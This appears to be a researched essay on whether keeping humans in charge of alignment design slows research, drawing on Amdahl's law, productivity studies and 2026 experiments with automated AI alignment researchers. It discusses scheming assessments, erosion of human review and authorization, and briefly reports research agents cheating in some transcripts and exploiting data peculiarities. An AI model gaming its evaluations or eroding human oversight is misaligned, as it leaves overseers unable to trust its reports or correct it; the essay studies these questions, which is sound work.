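# Does keeping humans in charge of alignment designs make the research too slow?

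## What it means for humans to hold the overall design

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, while capabilities research is work on making them able to do more. Alignment in this sense concerns what a system is trying to do, not how capable or moral it is. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* points out that an aligned system might be too stupid to succeed at its task, and another might run a massive phishing attack exactly as a scammer wished. The field is small. Transformer cites an estimate that about 100 full-time researchers were thinking seriously about catastrophic risks from AI when OpenAI introduced GPT-1, an early ancestor of the model behind ChatGPT, and that the number had increased sixfold by 2025.

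AI systems can now do a good part of alignment research, including writing the code, running standard experiments and reading through the results. People still mostly decide the overall design, which is the top-level plan for making a system safe. The plan sets out the parts, how they fit together, and the argument that the whole works. Design authority is the power to choose, change and approve that plan. Whether human design authority makes the research too slow depends on what counts as having it, which is hard to define.

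### The plan to automate alignment research

In March 2022, Jan Leike, then on OpenAI's alignment team, argued that finding a once-and-for-all solution to alignment may be outside the small set of problems humans can solve. He proposed the more modest goal of building an AI system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning its more capable successors. Such a system would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, since it could work faster and try more things in parallel. Judging an idea is also often easier than coming up with one, so people might pick the best of a hundred, or even a million, AI-generated ideas. Leike also warned that a system that speeds up alignment research is plausibly close to one that speeds up general AI progress even more.

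One commenter on Leike's proposal, *A minimal viable product for alignment*, agreed that getting good alignment research out of early AI systems matters about as much as doing the research oneself, but saw "tons of ways that delegating alignment can fail". The commenter's best, if slightly odd, argument for continuing to do the work by hand was that working a great deal on alignment is a good way to learn how to automate it.

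OpenAI took up the idea the following year, when *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. The team had 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured to date, and four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. Its goal was to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", an AI agent that could propose, run and evaluate alignment experiments. The team would use other AI systems to help supervise this agent on tasks that people find hard to evaluate, automate the search for problematic behaviour, and test the whole pipeline by training misaligned models on purpose to see whether the checks caught them. Leike told Daniel Filan on episode 24 of the podcast AXRP, *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), that the team would then ask the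 automated researcher to figure out how to align superintelligence.

The original plan kept humans in charge of the overall design only briefly. They would design the automated researcher, which would then design what came after.

The Superalignment team later collapsed, and Leike now leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic. He has kept to the plan, and in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) he says the job is to build a model that is as good as its makers at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. Joe Carlsmith, now also at Anthropic, argued in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) that this is urgent because working out how to build superintelligence safely is plausibly a huge amount of difficult work, the time for it may be short, and humans are slow and scarce.

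Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, put the plan in general form. AI agents of generation N work with human researchers on techniques for aligning generation N+1. The end product is an "overall safety assessment", an estimate of the probability

P(agent N+1 is not scheming | evidence),

where scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimate is good enough, the developer deploys agent N+1, which then joins the workforce that assesses agent N+2. People delegate a larger share of the research at each turn. The scheme needs a starting agent that is not scheming, and it relies on each gap in capability being small enough for the current generation to deal with.

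### Four levels of automation

A scale in *Automation collapse*, a 2024 post from the UK AI Safety Institute, helps locate the point in that cycle where people stop holding the design. The post treats automating AI safety as developing an algorithm that takes in data and outputs safe, highly capable AI systems. The scale's levels differ in who writes the algorithm and what humans check.

1. Humans write the overall algorithm, and AI systems fill in the details. The humans are confident that the details do not compromise its safety.
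2. AI writes the algorithm, and humans check it by looking at experimental results on the systems it trains.
3. AI writes the algorithm, and humans check the algorithm itself, reading the prose and mathematics that explain why it works as well as the results.
4. Humans defer. They trust the AI to know when it is right and do not check.

Level 1 is where humans have full authority over the design. One of the post's examples is interpretability research (the study of what goes on inside a model) in which a language model writes an explanation for each neuron. People have decided what the explanations are for. Each explanation is a bounded subproblem, a task with a stated goal and limits that a developer can give to an AI without giving it the overall design.

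At level 2, humans may still have a rough idea of which kind of scheme would be good, but an AI "controller" does the high-level exploration. It works in an environment where it can generate data, sample from models and launch training jobs. Humans no longer write the plan, but they still set the experiments that test whatever the controller produces. The institute's authors argue that a level 2 scheme therefore deserves the same scrutiny as a human-written one, and in that sense reduces to level 1.

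At level 3, people regain the ability to reject a design because its argument is bad, even when its numbers are good. But much now depends on their ability to follow arguments written by an AI, perhaps about kinds of experiment that nobody has run before. The authors advise developers to settle beforehand what the standards of evidence will be and who will do the checking. Human work therefore need not shrink steadily with each level, and a level 3 scheme can easily require more human reading than a level 2 scheme. The reading stops only at level 4, which the authors leave aside because it requires more capable AI than plans for automated alignment normally start with.

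Design authority comes in degrees, and a developer can lose it gradually. One reader of the post asked how the humans at level 1 become confident that the AI's details are harmless. If they do it by running tests, level 1 starts to look like level 2 on a smaller scale. A reply to another reader partly answers this question. According to that reply, a scheme is "less automated" mainly because there are tighter limits on what the controller can do, so people define more of the structure and can analyse it more easily.

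### Execution, review, direction-setting and authorization

The levels also bundle together several jobs that can come apart. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from Apollo Research, take the bundle to pieces. "Handoff" is their word for the gradual transfer of AI development from people to AI agents, and they track it through these functions:

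- **Execution** is doing the work, such as writing research code or generating training data.
- **Review** is checking the work, both for harmful behaviour and for quality.
- **Direction-setting** is deciding which research questions to investigate and which experiments to run.
- **Authorization** is approving steps whose effects would be severe or hard to reverse if the decision were wrong. Examples are an expensive training run, a deployment, or a loosening of oversight over AI agents.

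Humans can keep one form of control, such as direction-setting, authorization or review, while losing another. In an Anthropic project that Pistillo and colleagues cite, AI agents designed every experiment, and direction-setting was "the only meaningful role a human played". Even that may overstate the human's role, because Pistillo and colleagues define direction-setting to include choosing experiments. The human seems to have chosen the research questions and little else. A safety committee could have authorization without direction-setting if it approved every deployment while AI agents chose what to study and which evidence the committee saw. An auditor with full access to the work but no power to stop it would have only review.

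Design authority combines several items on the list. Humans who hold it must set the direction of the plan, authorize changes to it, and review enough to know what they are authorizing, but they need to do hardly any of the execution. Leike writes in *Alignment is not solved* that decisions based on research taste are "only a very small fraction of the time we spend doing alignment research", but that fraction can include all the design decisions.

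The functions also depend on each other. Pistillo and colleagues warn that once AI agents set research priorities, people may lose sight of which goals the agents are pursuing and why, which would make human review of everything downstream less effective. Giving up direction-setting therefore also weakens review, even if the number of reviewers stays the same.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Even as AI improves, design is harder to automate than coding because it is a different kind of task. Bowkis and colleagues use a distinction that Leike drew in a 2024 post, "Crisp and fuzzy tasks". A crisp task, such as proving a mathematical result or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on whether an answer is right. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether the output is good. Crisp and fuzzy are the two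 ends of a spectrum.

Fuzziness alone causes little trouble. People judge very well whether a picture shows a bus, even though nobody can write down exactly what makes it one. The harder tasks are those where human judgement is itself systematically flawed, which Bowkis and colleagues call "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks". Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought light travelled through. Physicists widely accepted it without good evidence, and gave it up only after the Michelson–Morley experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. In the argument about alignment, "fuzzy task" nearly always means this harder kind, as it does from here on.

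Capabilities research has fuzzy tasks too, such as judging whether a research idea is good. Charlie Griffin notes in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026) that this is hard to judge in isolation, but that a good capabilities idea eventually improves performance on benchmarks. Alignment researchers have no equivalent test, because they want to know whether a deployed system will take misaligned actions and cannot safely deploy a dangerous one to find out. They have to work with proxies (tests of honesty, probes of a model's internals, experiments on weaker models) and then judge how informative the proxies are.

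Bowkis and colleagues single out these tasks as fuzzy: judging proxies, combining many pieces of evidence that may share the same hidden assumption, and steering a whole body of research. These are very nearly the tasks that make up the overall design, so keeping design authority with humans leaves them doing the part of the work at which human judgement is least reliable. A critic of the human role can argue that people are protecting a job they do badly. A defender can answer that an AI trained on flawed human judgements will also make errors, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that human reviewers are less likely to catch errors of that kind. The evidence so far favours the defender, because nobody has shown a reliable way to train AI on such tasks. Leike himself reports that Anthropic's alignment researchers spent a good part of 2025 on hard fuzzy tasks without making much progress.

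Work that looks well defined also depends on fuzzy judgement. An AI agent that tests another model for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to build the scenario and how to interpret what happened. Bowkis and colleagues point out that these choices feed into the larger judgement of whether the experiment was valid. A reader of *Alignment is not solved* similarly told Leike that judgement runs through the entire workflow and that double-checking all of it would be impractical. Leike replied that most of these calls arguably do not matter that much. Neither offered a measurement. If the reader is right, though, people can formally set the direction of research while thousands of small choices made elsewhere determine it.

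### Why the choice of metric is conceptual work

In *Three types of automated alignment work*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2026) classifies alignment work by what it produces. Empirical alignment research involves designing and running experiments, given some idea of the goal. Conceptual alignment research improves understanding of the goal and how to achieve it, including how to measure it. Direct alignment work makes particular AI systems more aligned, for instance by auditing their training data. He compares empirical research to science and direct work to engineering. Carlsmith had earlier distinguished empirical from conceptual research, and hoped that large amounts of automated empirical work would help people automate the conceptual work safely.

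Cotton-Barratt classes the design of metrics and benchmarks as conceptual work. He admits that this goes against current practice, since researchers usually build the metric and run the experiment together, and the metric is often the hardest part. He separates the two because running experiments to see which training method raises a given metric takes almost the same skills as automated capabilities research, so AI will probably learn to do it whether or not anyone makes a special effort. Choosing the metric is harder to automate because there is no verifiable signal of what counts as progress. AI could easily take over the rest of empirical research while people are still arguing about what to measure. A better specification of the target would then become more valuable, because so much cheap AI labour would be available to pursue it.

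Under this division, the overall design is mostly conceptual research. The exception is an extreme form of direct alignment work that Cotton-Barratt imagines, in which a system that already cares enough about being aligned reflects on its own training and steers itself further in that direction. People might choose every metric in such a project and still not hold the design, because the system would have come up with part of the plan for making itself safe.

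### Three cases

**A human fixes the metric and an AI finds the method.** This already happens. In weak-to-strong research, where a weaker model supervises the training of a stronger one, researchers score a method by the "performance gap recovered":

(score of the strong model under weak supervision − score of the weak model) ÷ (best score the strong model could reach − score of the weak model).

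If the weak model scores 60, the strong model could reach 80, and a method gets it to 75, the method has recovered 0.75 of the gap. Humans devised this measure, and AI agents now search for methods that raise it. Under Cotton-Barratt's division, the humans did the conceptual part. They hold the overall design if they have already planned what weak-to-strong training contributes to safety and what else must hold, because finding the method is then a bounded subproblem. They don't hold it if the high score is itself the reason for trusting the finished system, because they have written only a test. Cotton-Barratt also warns that developers may be better at devising sound training than at measuring its results. If so, optimizing the best available metric could leave them with a less aligned system than following their best guess would have.

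**An AI offers ten designs and a human picks one.** Leike's argument of 2022 favours this arrangement, since judging is often easier than inventing. How much the human adds depends on the judging, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that one machine-written design in five is sound, and that the human passes every sound design, catches a fraction *d* of the unsound ones, and picks at random from what is left. The chance that the chosen design is sound is then

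0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × (1 − *d*)).

If a human catches 90% of bad designs, the design she picks is sound 71% of the time; if she catches half, it is sound 33% of the time. Giving her a hundred designs makes it more likely that at least one passes her review, but doesn't make the one she picks more likely to be sound. (A judge who can rank designs reliably gains more from having many to choose from, which is presumably what Leike had in mind.) The calculation also assumes that the designs are independent, which Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to doubt. Designs from one model share its weights and training data, so all ten may have the same flaw. Training on human approval also tends to leave behind the flaws that humans miss, which lowers the catch rate, *d*. The human holds design authority if she can follow the arguments, reject all ten designs, and change the one she likes. If she must accept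 one of the ten unchanged, she has no power over what the plans contain.

**A human approves an AI's design after two minutes' reading.** Formally this is authorization, and an organisation chart would show a human in charge. In the formula above, *d* is now close to zero, and the chance of a sound design is 20%, the same as with no human at all. Pistillo and colleagues describe how the volume and speed of AI output force reviewers either to rubber-stamp the work or to pass the review to more AI agents. They quote one company's admission that "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand". In substance this is level 4, deference, but without the grounds for trust that would justify it. The length of the review matters less than whether the person would have refused a bad design and could say why the whole design is supposed to work. Someone who spent months working out the plan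 may need only two minutes to approve a small change to it.

Humans hold the overall design when some of them understand the argument for it well enough to tell if it is inadequate, and have the power to change or stop it. People need time to reach that understanding, and AI agents may sit idle while they do. The resulting delay is the extra calendar time a project takes because some of its steps wait for people. Is the delay long enough to leave alignment research behind the systems it has to make safe? Will competition push developers to stop accepting the delay, whatever its length? Does some of the delay protect against errors that faster research would let through?

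## How human steps limit the speed of research

Suppose a research project would take a team 50 weeks without AI. Ten of those weeks go into steps that people want to keep doing themselves, such as choosing the design, reading the main results and deciding what to do next. AI agents do the other 40 weeks of work ten times faster, in four weeks. The project then takes 14 weeks, which is about 3.6 times faster, even though four fifths of the work is done ten times faster.

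### Amdahl's law

The computer architect Gene Amdahl made the general point in 1967 about machines with many processors. Extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share out among themselves, so the remaining part comes to take up most of the running time. The same reasoning applies to a research project. Set its original length to 1, let *h* be the share of that time that stays with people, and let everything else run *s* times faster. The human steps still take *h* and the rest takes (1 − *h*)/*s*, so

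speed-up = 1 ÷ (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*).

In the example, *h* is 0.2 and *s* is 10, so the speedup is 1 ÷ 0.28, or about 3.6. Making the agents even faster helps less and less. At *s* = 100, the project takes 10.4 weeks. With infinitely fast agents, it would still take the ten weeks that people need, so it can never run more than 5 times as fast as it did originally. In general, the maximum speedup is 1 ÷ *h*. The human steps always take ten weeks, but their share of the project's time rises from 20% before automation to 71% at *s* = 10 and 96% at *s* = 100.

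The symbol *h* measures the time human steps take, not how much authority humans have. Suppose that for three of the ten human weeks, finished results are waiting for someone to read them. If the team starts reading them every day, *h* falls from 0.2 to 0.14 and the ceiling rises from 5 to about 7, while humans keep all their authority over the design. But *h* falls just as much if the agents start approving their own changes of plan for three weeks' worth of decisions. A developer who wants to keep design authority should therefore look for ways to reduce waiting before letting agents approve more decisions.

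### Why the incentive to delegate grows

Now suppose the team hands half of the remaining human work to the agents, so that *h* falls from 0.2 to 0.1. The benefit depends on how fast the agents are.

| Speed of delegated work (*s*) | Project speed-up at *h* = 0.2 | Project speed-up at *h* = 0.1 | Gain from the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.67 | 1.82 | 9% |
| 10 | 3.57 | 5.26 | 47% |
| 100 | 4.81 | 9.17 | 91% |

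Cutting five weeks of human work shortens the project from 30 weeks to 27.5 when agents are twice as fast as people, and from 10.4 weeks to about 5.5 when they are a hundred times as fast. Those five weeks are about a sixth of the original schedule in the first case and nearly half in the second.

Pistillo and colleagues conclude that each further step towards full handoff yields a greater speed-up than the last, so holding back means forgoing more and more speed. The arithmetic supports this, and the effect is largest at the very end. At *s* = 100, cutting the human share of the work from 0.2 to 0.1 nearly doubles the speed of the project, but cutting it from 0.1 to zero makes the project almost 11 times faster. The last decisions people hand over will presumably be the ones they are most reluctant to give up, and handing those over would save the most time. Competition between developers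 strengthens the incentive to do so, but a developer with a deadline and no rivals would have it too.

A developer who cared only about speed could even put up with a good many mistakes. Suppose that people never approve a bad plan, that agents sometimes do, and that a project with a bad plan has to start again from scratch. At *s* = 2, halving the human share stops paying once about 8% of attempts fail. At *s* = 10 it pays until 32% fail, and at *s* = 100 until 48% do. (This assumes that somebody notices each failure, which in alignment research is a lot to assume.)

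### One project or many

So far the person in the example has worked on one project at a time, and she spends four of every 14 weeks waiting for the agents. If she fills those gaps with other projects, she can finish one every ten weeks, five times the original rate. Each project still takes at least 14 weeks, and longer if she is busy with another project when it needs her.

Working on several projects at once therefore raises her output to its maximum of 1 ÷ *h*, but does not shorten the delay on any one of them. A second lead researcher would double the output again, but would shorten a given project only if the two could divide its human steps between them. They could easily divide the checking of separate results, but the overall design is much harder to divide because somebody has to understand the whole argument.

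The delay from human steps matters more than total output when a developer is waiting for one approved design before it trains its next model. If the developer instead needs answers to a hundred bounded subproblems, output matters more, and a few people can keep many agents busy.

### Other assumptions behind the formula

Amdahl's law also assumes that the rest of the project stops during every human step, when other work often continues. Only delays on the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must follow one another, lengthen the project. If a researcher spends three days reading an earlier result during a two-week training run, her reading doesn't delay the project.

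Developers can move some safety reviews off the critical path in the same way. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's statement that people almost always review flagged records of AI activity within a week. If the agents keep working in the meantime, the developer avoids a delay but gives up some protection, because the review can't prevent what the agents have already done.

The formula can instead underestimate the delay from human steps if *h* counts only working time. A ten-minute decision can delay the work by a weekend if an agent needs it on Friday evening, so *h* has to include the time spent waiting for a decision as well as the time spent making it.

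The human steps may also take longer as agents speed up, because faster agents produce more for people to read. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study of the company's own workforce, reports that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. Employees have turned instead to "meta-work", such as building tools to keep track of agents and monitoring what they do. Work on setting up, directing and supervising AI systems rose from 10% of interactive AI sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. If such supervision added 2.5 weeks to the ten human weeks in the example, the project would take 16.5 weeks at *s* = 10, and the ceiling would drop from 5 to 4.

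Agents that need less steering should reduce the human share of the time again, though perhaps not by much. An earlier internal study at Anthropic found that the number of actions its coding agent, Claude Code, took between human inputs had risen from about 10 to about 20 in six months. That halves the number of interruptions for the same number of actions, but it halves the human time only if checking 20 actions takes no longer than checking 10.

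Computing power, or compute, may be a tighter limit than people are. Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate by leading AI researchers that a company with all the world's most brilliant people, but a hundredth of the compute, would probably make less progress than it does today. In the formula, an experiment that can't run any faster has the same effect as a human step. Suppose that five of the 40 delegated weeks are training runs that can't be sped up. At *s* = 10, the project takes 18.5 weeks instead of 14. If agents also took over all the human steps, at the same tenfold speed, it would take 9.5 weeks, so removing people would make the project about twice as fast. Without the fixed training runs, the same change would make it 2.8 times as fast, so a shortage of compute weakens the case for removing people.

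The last assumption is that the team does the same work as before, only faster. In practice, people choose different work when tasks take less time. Suppose a researcher spends an hour with an agent and gets ten analyses, each of which would have taken her two hours by hand. She appears to have done 20 hours' work in one. But if only two of the analyses were worth two hours of anybody's time, and the others were just nice to have, she has gained closer to four hours' work.

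Even careful estimates of time savings can include tasks that nobody would have bothered to do by hand. *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), a note from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses an AI model to judge how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce what an agent produced. It excludes failed tasks, abandoned work, and the overhead of setting up and managing the agents. These exclusions remove much of the spurious saving, but they don't remove successful tasks of this kind.

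### Agents that wait 80% of the time

The best-known figure on human bottlenecks comes from the Anthropic workforce study, published in October 2026. Pistillo and colleagues quote its finding that sessions with Claude, the company's AI model, "amount to around 80% idly waiting for human input". Hale (2026), in *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older*, specifies that this is a share of the time in interactive sessions, in which an employee directs the agent. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, misreports it as 80% of session delays.

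If agents work only a fifth of the time, Anthropic could, under some conditions, go five times faster by not making them wait. Suppose human steps took 20% of a project's original time (*h* = 0.2) and agents now do the rest 16 times faster (*s* = 16). The project runs 4 times faster than it originally did and spends 80% of its time on human steps. Removing those steps would make it run 20 times faster than it originally did, a further fivefold gain.

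But during some of the time an agent spends waiting, a person is reading its work and thinking about what to do next. If that thinking is needed, an AI replacing the person would have to do it, which also takes time. If the AI did it 16 times faster than the person, the research would go four times as fast. If the AI were only twice as fast, which is more plausible for the kind of judgement AI is worst at, the research would go about 1.7 times as fast.

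The larger difficulty is that a project involves more than one session. According to Wilmers and colleagues, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour that employees worked in August 2026. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* reports that the ratio was 19 to one in the company's research organisations. At such ratios, most people must be running several agents at once, so each agent waits while its user attends to the others.

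If a researcher's agents each work for ten minutes and then need ten minutes of her attention, she completes three rounds an hour with one session open, and the agent waits half the time. With two sessions she is never idle and completes six rounds an hour, though each agent still waits half the time. Opening more sessions doesn't increase her output, because she has no time left, but each agent waits longer, 80% of the time with five sessions and 90% with ten. The reasoning that turned 80% into a possible fivefold gain would put her possible gain at twofold with two sessions and tenfold with ten, even though she completes six rounds an hour in both cases.

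If none of her ten agents needed her, they could do ten times as much as they do now. But research would speed up tenfold only if the unattended work were as good as the attended work and the company had the compute to run it. A waiting session mostly leaves chips free to serve someone else, so the 80% doesn't mean that four fifths of the company's capacity is wasted. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that the report does not cover whether keeping agents busy is important to the business.

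Agents also wait for things other than people. Blahunka (2026), in *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, describes an overnight run in which coding agents built 11 features of a phone app, one after another, in 14.6 hours. Another AI session acted as manager, approving the plans and merging the finished work. The model was working 26% of the time. The rest went to builds, tests and other tool calls, and to idle time between messages. After a few changes to the set-up, the next run produced twice as many features. This is one developer's app, and an AI agent did the timing, with an expected error of about 10%. Still, it shows that an agent can spend about three quarters of its time waiting even when no person is approving its steps.

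The workforce study has better data on output than on idleness. Financial Express reports that code commits (saved changes to the code) per engineer rose 5.1 times between December 2025 and May 2026. Contracts processed per legal employee rose 3.1 times, deals closed per salesperson 1.7 times, and hires per recruiter 1.4 times. The gains are smallest where the work depends most on dealing with other people, as Amdahl's law would predict, although demand for the work could also explain some of the pattern. These figures measure output across many pieces of work, so they don't show how much sooner any particular project finished, and commits are only a distant proxy for research results.

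### Serial labor acceleration

A better measure than idle time or commits must cover everything researchers do, including the work AI doesn't help with. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, describes one he calls "serial labor acceleration" in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an April 2026 post from Redwood Research. It is the value of *X* at which a company would be indifferent between keeping its AI assistance and giving it up to have every employee become *X* times faster at all their activities, including meetings and thinking.

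Greenblatt separates this from other things that people mean by a productivity gain:

- **Parallel labor acceleration** asks how many times larger the company would have to be, with new staff of similar skill and no AI, to be as productive as it is now. A company gains much less from four times as many people than from people who work four times as fast.
- **Current work acceleration** asks how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI. Last week's work may include plenty that nobody would have done without it.
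- **The fraction of work done by AI** can mean, for instance, the share of lines of code that an AI wrote. It says little about speed. In the table above, an AI that does 90% of the work at twice human speed makes the project only 1.82 times faster.

The post responded to a claim by Anthropic about Mythos Preview, a model that was new and not publicly available at the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a March 2026 poll of 130 employees on its research teams, in which the median respondent reported producing about 4 times as much with the model as without any AI. Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that this meant a serial labor acceleration of 4. He guessed, with low confidence, that the acceleration was about 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone.

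Such polls have since produced even larger numbers, and by October 2026 Anthropic's employees were estimating in informal votes that the latest model made them up to 12 times faster. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered this very weak evidence, since the employees had put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals is not the same as speeding up the whole company. Amdahl's law is another reason for caution, because someone who works 12 times faster on the tasks she has in mind when answering may be no faster at the rest of her job.

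Greenblatt also offers a way to get from labour to progress. He guesses that the speed of research on better AI methods goes roughly as

(serial labor acceleration)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45.

If researchers work 4 times faster with the same compute, research goes about 2.15 times faster. He attributes about two thirds of AI progress to this research and the rest to larger training runs, so overall progress would be about 1.75 times faster. His own guess is a 1.55-fold labour gain, which would speed up overall progress by a little under 20%. The exponents are uncertain. He finds both 0.3 and 0.7 plausible for labour, and with those values a fourfold labour gain would make research anywhere from 1.5 to 2.6 times faster.

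Even if Anthropic could turn all that waiting into a fivefold gain in labour, research would go only about 2.4 times faster by this formula. The formula describes capabilities research, and nobody has estimated the exponents for alignment. Conceptual work on the overall design needs hardly any compute, so the labour exponent should be higher there, and human delay should matter more.

Greenblatt's April guess now looks low. In November, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* With Greenblatt's constants, doubling the pace would require a serial labor acceleration of about 5.3, so either the labor acceleration increased a lot after April or the constants are inaccurate.

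### What eight times as much code implies

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors each merged about 8 times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity, since lines of code measure quantity and not quality. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried that year to work out what the increase would imply for "researcher uplift", his term for much the same thing as serial labor acceleration.

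His simplest model, a standard one in economics called Cobb–Douglas, combines coding with everything else a researcher does:

research output = (code)^0.5 × (other work)^0.5.

The exponents reflect an assumption that researchers spent about half their time coding before AI. If AI gives no help with the other half, an eightfold increase in code raises research output by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

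The model lets extra code make up for a shortage of thinking, and this assumption might determine its answer. Kwa therefore varied how easily one can replace the other. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers have no use for so much more of it, and they shift their time to the thinking that limits their progress. They would then produce 8 times as much code only if they could write about 23 times as much per hour, and a speed-up that large frees a lot of time for everything else. If code is a good substitute, researchers shift their time to coding, and a much smaller speed-up per hour explains the same amount of code. Over a wide middle range the two effects nearly cancel, and the estimate stays within about 3% of 2.8.

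The case at the far end of the range matters most for human bottlenecks. In this case, other work is a strict bottleneck, so each unit of research needs a fixed amount of thinking to go with its code, and extra code alone adds nothing. Even if coding took no time, researchers could at most double the time they spend on other work, from half their week to all of it. Their research output and the amount of code they can use could then at most double, which is Amdahl's law with *h* = 0.5. Since code output rose eightfold, Kwa concludes that other work can't have been a strict bottleneck.

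The conclusion follows only if researchers write code because it's useful. One could instead argue that other work probably is a bottleneck, so much of the new code must be worth little. For other work to be a strict bottleneck, at least three quarters of the code would have to add nothing. That is a large share, though some of the code is certainly padding. In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. Adjusting for the middle of that range, about 1.8, reduces the eightfold increase to 4.4 and the simple model's uplift to 2.1. If half of the remaining code was also unneeded, the uplift is about 1.5. Software developers who discussed Kwa's estimate described both effects in their own work. One said that agents let the team test more product ideas more cheaply, but that it found good ones about as often as before.

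Kwa's central estimate for Anthropic's researchers is about 2.5, and he thinks a figure below 2 is unlikely. Others at METR disagree, and one colleague thought the limitations Kwa listed were enough to invalidate the argument. The disagreement seems reasonable, because the estimate depends heavily on a single count of lines of code. His argument against a strict bottleneck is stronger, because the amount of useful code has more than doubled even after large discounts for padding. For example, dividing by 1.8 for verbosity and again by 1.5 for low-value code still leaves almost three times as much useful code as before.

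### The human as the serial component

In 2023, before there were any agents whose speed could be measured, a proposal called "Cyborgism" recommended speeding up alignment research with AI tools that a person steers at every step, rather than with agents that work on their own. One commenter objected, citing Amdahl's law, that the person would be the serial component that everything else has to wait for, so agents working alone would overtake any human-steered process. The commenter would have been very surprised if the approach increased the rate of research by even 50%.

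Another participant agreed that full AI agency would eventually win, but replied that it "isn't set in stone how far human-steered AI can go". They argued that alignment researchers should therefore build the tools and knowledge to keep people in the loop for as long as possible.

If AI can speed up research by at most 50%, then by Amdahl's law people must still do at least two thirds of the original work. That limit now looks much too pessimistic, at least for capabilities research at Anthropic. METR found that people there still control the research and use AI mainly as an assistant, yet the company's pace has about doubled. The limit looked plausible in 2023, when language models could do little research without constant help.

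The reply has held up better, because the ceiling on speed depends on how small a share of the time, *h*, people can take while staying in charge of the design. That share could be very small if Leike is right that judgements of research taste take up only a very small fraction of the time. At *h* = 0.02 the ceiling is a 50-fold speedup, and a project would probably run short of compute long before reaching it. But people in charge of the design also need time to understand what they are deciding, and that part of *h* tends to grow as agents produce more.

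## What human direction adds in experiments with AI researchers

A person who directs a research project slows it down while she reads, thinks and decides. Researchers can test what her direction adds by having a team of AI agents work without it and seeing what gets worse. Several groups ran something close to that experiment in 2026. In some studies, agents working alone did as well as people or better. In others, they did all the engineering but produced nothing worth publishing. Most of the difference in results seems to come from how much people had decided before the agents started.

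### Finding a method when people have fixed the measure

The best results for undirected agents come from Anthropic. In August 2026 the company published a study, since revised, in which Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked AI agents to find training methods that reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour. The ten are:

- deception
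- sycophancy (giving up the truth to agree with the user)
- jailbreaks (complying with a harmful request in disguise)
- prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document)
- power seeking
- hallucination
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking (exploiting a stand-in for the goal)
- concealing uncertainty

For each failure, people chose a small open model to repair and three to five benchmarks to measure progress.

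Four agents began by surveying the published literature. Five others, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel. Each agent read the survey and a shared leaderboard, searched the web, ranked a few candidate methods, and wrote a short paper on its top choice before seeing any results. An AI monitor checked the code against the rules, which forbade copying from a stronger model or training on benchmark data. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, sent it to a separate evaluator, posted the score for the others to read, and started again. The search continued for 48 hours or until the scores stopped rising.

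On each benchmark, a method was scored by the fraction of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. The evaluator combined these scores with a geometric mean, so a method had to improve the model on every benchmark to score above zero overall. It also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

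Scores rose on all ten failures. For all ten, the leading methods also beat the untrained model on benchmarks the agents never saw, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Petri, an automated audit that puts a model through adversarial conversations, showed improvements on almost every failure. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 transcripts (2.4%) for cheating.

In these runs a strong model repaired weaker ones, but the plan for automated alignment needs agents that can work on their successors. Chen and colleagues made an early attempt at this. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an unfinished version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8 and brought it to 65% on a Petri audit of the ten failures in about 60 hours. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scores 72%. The scores are close, but the agent spent those 60 hours optimizing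 for this audit, and Anthropic's training presumably targets more than ten failures.

Earlier in the year, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 agents a single open problem in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, finding better methods of weak-to-strong training. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 23% of the performance gap. Nine agents working in parallel recovered 97% in five days, for about $18,000.

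These methods generalized less well than the later ones. Wen and colleagues moved two of them from chat preference data to mathematics and code, and one failed on code. They also tried a leading method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, where it gained half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect they applied it badly, but add that the agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the data and models they work with.

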